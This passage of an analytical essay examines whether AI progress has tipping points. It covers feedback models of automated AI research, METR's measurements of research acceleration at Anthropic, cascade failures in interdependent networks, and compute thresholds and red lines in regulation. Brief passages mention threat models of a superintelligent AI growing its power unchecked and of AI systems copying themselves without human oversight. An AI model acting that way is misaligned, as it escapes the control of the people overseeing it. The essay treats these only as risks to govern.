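Another threshold claim is that AI research could accelerate sharply once AI does the research. Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean a rapid rise from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones, and they disagree about how abrupt it would be. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, reported ten events that each put some measure of technological progress more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, including the first nuclear weapons. One large invention is enough to cause such a jump, whereas the argument for runaway AI progress relies on feedback.

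Let R be all the research effort that has so far gone into AI software, and suppose that each doubling of R doubles the software's ability r times. If AI does all the research, the rate at which new effort arrives is proportional to that ability, so in suitable units

dR/dt = Rʳ

Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Doublings slow down if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the improved AI's ability to find them, and speed up if r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

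| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years in total |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years in total |

No real system completes infinitely many doublings. As software approaches physical limits, r must fall below 1 and end the explosion.

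The value r = 1 is a threshold between two long-run outcomes, but growth doesn't change abruptly as r passes it. At r = 1.05, each doubling is only 3.4% shorter than the last, which few measurements could detect. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If output followed the equation with r = 1.2, growth would be explosive in the mathematical sense but still slow by Christiano's definition, because it would take ten doublings for the doubling time to shrink from four years to one.

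Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research, with a median of 1.2. That range is too wide to show which side of the threshold AI is on.

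The main objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software does not create more chips. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so four times the labour with the same chips only doubles the effective research effort. The equation becomes dR/dt = R^(r/2), and r must exceed 2 for growth to explode. With an r of 1.4, estimated from years in which labour and computing power grew together, each doubling would take 1.23 times as long as the last.

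If computing power is harder to replace than this, progress could stall sooner. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. The result depended on what they assumed about experiments. Labour could readily substitute for computing power in one version of their model, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models.

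### Steady doubling in METR's task measurements

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

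Steady doubling is not a tipping point, however fast it is. The horizon takes 3.6 months to go from four hours to eight, and another 3.6 to go from eight to sixteen. Eight hours, the length of a working day, may matter to an employer, but the doubling time stays the same when the horizon passes it.

We also can't infer the strength of the feedback from steady doubling. In the equation above, steady doubling requires r = 1, but if companies add people and chips at a constant percentage rate, software improves at a constant percentage rate for any value of r. A shorter doubling time could come from stronger feedback or from a new method that raises the growth rate once. Epoch AI, a research group, links an earlier acceleration in several measures to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much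 on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for very long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

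Equal multiples on the chart may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model family could move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range while improving at a steady underlying rate. This cannot explain the pace of 2026, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

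Models perform less impressively outside these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps weaken any forecast that treats the time horizon as a direct measure of research ability.

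### What the speed-up at Anthropic shows about feedback

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence of feedback. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is a score that combines many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

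METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. If the 80% estimate is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for AI progress to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of it, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, and Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms depend on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,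 labour must rise by the square of that range, or a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra settles on a factor of about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

On these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress took ten times the labour. Feedback that weak can still run away if the faster progress brings another large gain in labour soon enough, and Cotra considers continued compounding a reasonable default. But a doubled pace does not by itself show that the feedback will run away, because the feedback from Arctic sea ice can also double a change without running away.

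A one-off improvement is also harder to rule out from public data alone. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models could fit a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models do not fit this pattern, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

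The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Revenue also pays for chips, which creates a second feedback loop and could loosen the limit on experiments.

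Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the research loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort improves AI. The speed-up is strong evidence for the first link. Progress also roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from having much effect. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could appear later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

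On the third link, Davidson sees only slight evidence that research effort yields more than expected, and concludes that progress after full automation "could go either way". To show that r exceeds 1, researchers would need to see doubling times keep shrinking after AI had taken over the research, with computing power held fixed. During METR's study, Anthropic's computing power was still growing and people were doing the most important parts of the research.

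## From 2024 to 2026: thresholds for society and for regulators

Regulators may have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether its feedback is strong enough to cause runaway change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, argue that regulators should act on incomplete evidence. The paper treats AI, the companies that build it and the society that uses it as a complex system, in which many interacting parts make the whole hard to predict.

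They find five properties of complex systems in AI. Growth is nonlinear, with the computation used to train models rising four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. New abilities appear suddenly. Feedback loops form when a model's output changes the data that later models learn from, as when forecasts of house prices influence the prices. Failures can cascade because many products rely on the same few models and share their defects. All this makes catastrophic failures more likely, for example if AI controlled the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on.

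Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to water freezing or boiling, a comparison that *Complex systems science in the AI era* repeats. Physicists know which quantity to vary to make water freeze or boil and at what point it will change, but for AI the claim is only that new abilities appear at "a certain threshold" in training or in the computation a model uses to answer. The main recent example is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark when earlier models had solved 2%. This example compares scores between different models, so it has the same weakness as the charts of 2022.

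The preprint, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), called the same abilities "unpredictable" instead of "sudden" and the catastrophic failures "tail risks", meaning rare but extreme ones. The published wording is closer to the language of tipping points, but the evidence for a threshold is no stronger. Neither version names a control parameter, an alternative stable state or a warning signal. Of the three properties that Abrams and colleagues require of a tipping point, only feedback has much support here.

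The paper makes three proposals. First, regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, for instance when a widely used stock-trading tool turns out to have a flaw. Second, rules should adapt as information comes in. The EU can already change its list of high-risk AI uses, but the law doesn't specify what information should prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, since no rule can anticipate everything. Third, regulators should set thresholds for acting on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The published version adds a warning that opponents of regulation can exploit the demand for more evidence.

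### Does the cost of delay multiply?

The case for acting early rests on the claim that delay often multiplies harm, while the burdens of early action only add up. It draws on *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, in which Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021) argue that the usual legal standards of proportionality and evidence assume a stable situation. For example, closing a border does the most good before an infection has spread, when the evidence is weakest.

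Harm that doubles every month is 64 times larger after six months. Suppose the harm is now 1 unit and stopping its growth today has downsides equivalent to 5 units. Waiting six months adds 63 units of harm if the growth continues and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving aside the downsides of acting later, acting now is worth it on average if the chance of continued growth is above 5/63, about 8%.

The argument weakens quickly if growth levels off. If the harm follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 10 units, it reaches only 8.8 after six months, and the chance of growth needed to justify early action rises to 64%. An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart at the start, because after one month the harm is 1.8 units with the ceiling and 2.0 without it. The argument also weakens if people can undo the harm, because delay then leaves them with only the damage in the meantime and the work of repair.

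Losses from early action can also multiply. If a technology's benefits compound, a rule that slows it forgoes the compounded benefits, and nonlinear growth is the first property on the paper's own list. The argument therefore works best when a harm spreads by itself and is hard to undo, and when regulators can lift the restriction with little loss if they turn out to be wrong.

Officials can check whether an epidemic is spreading by estimating how many people each case infects. The outbreak grows when this number, a loop gain, is above 1. Nobody has a comparable number for a defective AI model. Kolt and colleagues leave usable thresholds for particular settings to future work.

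### Networks that fail together

The strongest technical support they cite is a model of two networks that depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint of a 2010 *Nature* paper, use the example of power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest cluster in its own network.

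If some stations are removed at random, their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop too, shutting down their stations, and the failures keep spreading between stations and computers until nothing more breaks.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and w the share still working at the end. If the links are random, the final state of a single network satisfies

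w = p(1 − e^(−kw))

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. In an interdependent pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so the chance is squared:

w = p(1 − e^(−kw))²

With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Survive the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
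| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks smoothly until only 25% of its nodes survive the initial failure, but the pair collapses when about 61.4% survive, with its working share falling from 31% to zero. Two solutions of the equation meet and vanish at that point, so the collapse is a fold bifurcation with p, the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, as the control parameter. The model therefore has both feedback and a threshold that follows from a mechanism.

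It is less clear whether the collapse would persist, because the model doesn't include repairs. Repairing stations alone would not restart the pair, since a repaired station would still lack a working computer, but engineers can restart equipment from outside. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the model with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003, and the country had its electricity back within about a day. The paper's map of the cascade is a simulation that assigns each server to the nearest power station, so it doesn't establish which equipment failed or in what order.

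The abrupt collapse depends on strong coupling. In simulations that Havlin and colleagues review, the collapse was abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on a node in the other, but the decline was smooth when only 10% did. Enough emergency power supplies can therefore make the decline smooth, as well as saving individual servers.

AI infrastructure does not yet look much like the strongly coupled version. Data centres need the grid, but the grid can largely run without them, and failures cannot pass back and forth when the dependence runs only one way. In the cooling-water example, the dependence would become mutual if the waterworks could not run without AI. A defect in a popular AI model could hit thousands of users at once, which would be serious, but they would fail from a common cause and not because they had brought each other down. The most relevant measure for the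 kind of collapse in the coupled model is the share of essential facilities that need AI and have no fallback.

Finance is harder to judge. Havlin and colleagues cite banks and insurers as interdependent networks and say these connections played a major role in the 2008 financial crisis. But banks fail because of their losses, not because they lose their link to a main cluster, and a central bank can lend to them.

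Forced selling is a more plausible mechanism. Suppose a 1% fall in prices forces investors to sell, and their sales lower prices by a further g%, where g is the loop gain. Each further fall forces more sales in the same proportion, so the total fall is 2% if g is 0.5 and 10% if g is 0.9. Firms that trade on the advice of the same AI model might sell at the same moment and push g towards 1. This is a reason for supervisors to measure how many firms share a model, but it doesn't show that markets are near a threshold. Some crashes also reverse quickly. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and regained most of the loss within an hour, whereas a wave of bankruptcies can do damage that lasts for years.

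### Harms that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies the idea of cascades to civilisation as a whole. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. In the version she calls decisive, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. Each gain in computing power makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing checks its growth. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse.

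Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario, is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then, several feedback loops have developed. Governments watch their citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. Trading systems react to one another and amplify market swings. The gains from AI go mostly to people who already have the resources to use it, which widens inequality further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

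This scenario depends on a threshold because a modest trigger has an irreversible result. The harvested population shows how this can happen. At a harvest rate of 2, an epidemic must kill about 73% of the population to cause a lasting collapse, but at a rate of 2.6 it must kill only 9%. Without a second stable state, the cyberattack would cause terrible damage, but society would then rebuild.

Kasirzadeh says that specifying the values of the thresholds is outside the paper's scope, and lists the warning signals among the open questions. She also does not identify what would keep a collapsed civilisation from recovering, which is a larger gap. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but trade and travel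 recovered, so it does little to show that a crisis can become permanent.

She also answers the objection that such a complex model cannot predict anything. She argues that complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring thresholds and warning signals. That is optimistic, because such signals performed poorly even in lakes with decades of records.

Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, makes a related argument that depends less on a threshold. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another worse, and that together they could amount to an existential catastrophe. The paper assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has insatiable goals. In that world, the harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality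 causes unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Wealthy people can shield themselves from the damage, so they have less reason to act.

None of this needs a sharp threshold, because the combined harm can exceed the sum of the separate harms even along a smooth curve. Bales notes that feedback loops are most worrying when the intensification "diminishes slowly, or not at all" from one round to the next. In Abrams and colleagues' terms, such a loop has a gain close to or above 1.

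Bales also explains persistence better. People who gain extreme power can use it to keep it. If institutions hand most decisions to AI, any group that stops using it may lose out to its competitors, so nobody can easily go back. Such a change could be permanent without passing a tipping point. A closely related worry about "gradual disempowerment" reached mainstream news in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

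Bales raises the best objection to both accounts in a footnote. Interactions between harms can also reduce the total harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Bales sets such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for identifying a danger, but we can't use the paper to judge how likely the danger is.

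### Limits that people choose

A declared threshold is a limit that people set in a law, policy or agreement, rather than one that researchers discover in a system's behaviour. Loose use of "tipping point" blurs this distinction. For example, TIME published an article by Perrigo on AI researchers' warnings under the headline *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), which refers to no threshold of either kind.

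Planetary boundaries are a good model of a declared threshold. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine limits on human pressure on the Earth. For carbon dioxide, they judged that danger began somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million and set the boundary at 350, the cautious end. They also set limits for processes with no known global threshold, such as the conversion of land to crops. They based these numbers on both scientific evidence and a judgement about how much risk to accept.

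The EU AI Act of 2024 sets a similar numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, though nobody suggests that it becomes dangerous at exactly that point.

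Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to justify a fixed threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using an eighth of the computation. Training computation also doesn't measure the gains from letting a model work longer on each answer. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as a first filter, because regulators can measure computation before a model is released and use it to decide which models need a closer look. A threshold is better understood as this kind of filter, provided that regulators keep updating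 it.

Kolt and colleagues object instead to the Act's definition of systemic risk. They argue that defining it by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on society makes it little more than another name for large-scale harm and ignores how failures spread between connected systems. The objection is sound because collapse in the network model depends on coupling. A modest AI system that hospitals and power companies cannot do without could matter more than a huge one that few people use. The Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can also consider a model's number of users.

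In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, supported by more than 200 prominent people and many organisations, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human oversight. These prohibitions limit conduct, so setting them doesn't require estimating a critical value. They are hard to define and enforce, however. For example, governments would have to decide how much advice an AI may give a nuclear commander before it shares control.

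Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has accelerated. As Cotra explains, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

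Nothing is known to change when progress becomes exactly twice as fast, and doubling the pace need not lead to runaway progress. But Kolt and colleagues recommend acting on expectations, and a rule that required observed proof might come into force too late.

The drawback is that outsiders must rely on the company's forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Even with a stated limit, the company and an evaluator with unusual access to its data could disagree about whether the limit had been passed months earlier.

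Declared limits can be useful even where no natural threshold exists. The danger of driving rises smoothly with speed, yet a speed limit gives drivers a clear rule and police something to check. A limit on AI likewise commits a company or government to a response before it has a strong reason to look for excuses. It also gives a margin of safety when nobody knows where the danger begins. But developers may stop just short of the limit, and people may assume that everything below it is safe. People may also mistake a chosen number for a natural threshold, as Kopp and colleagues warned about temperature targets.

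A natural threshold gives people a reason to cooperate when they know where it lies, because crossing it brings a certain loss. In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually contributed enough money to avoid a shared loss when they knew exactly how much was needed, and usually failed when they knew only a range. Crossing a declared threshold brings no automatic loss, so someone has to inspect the developers and penalise those who cross it.
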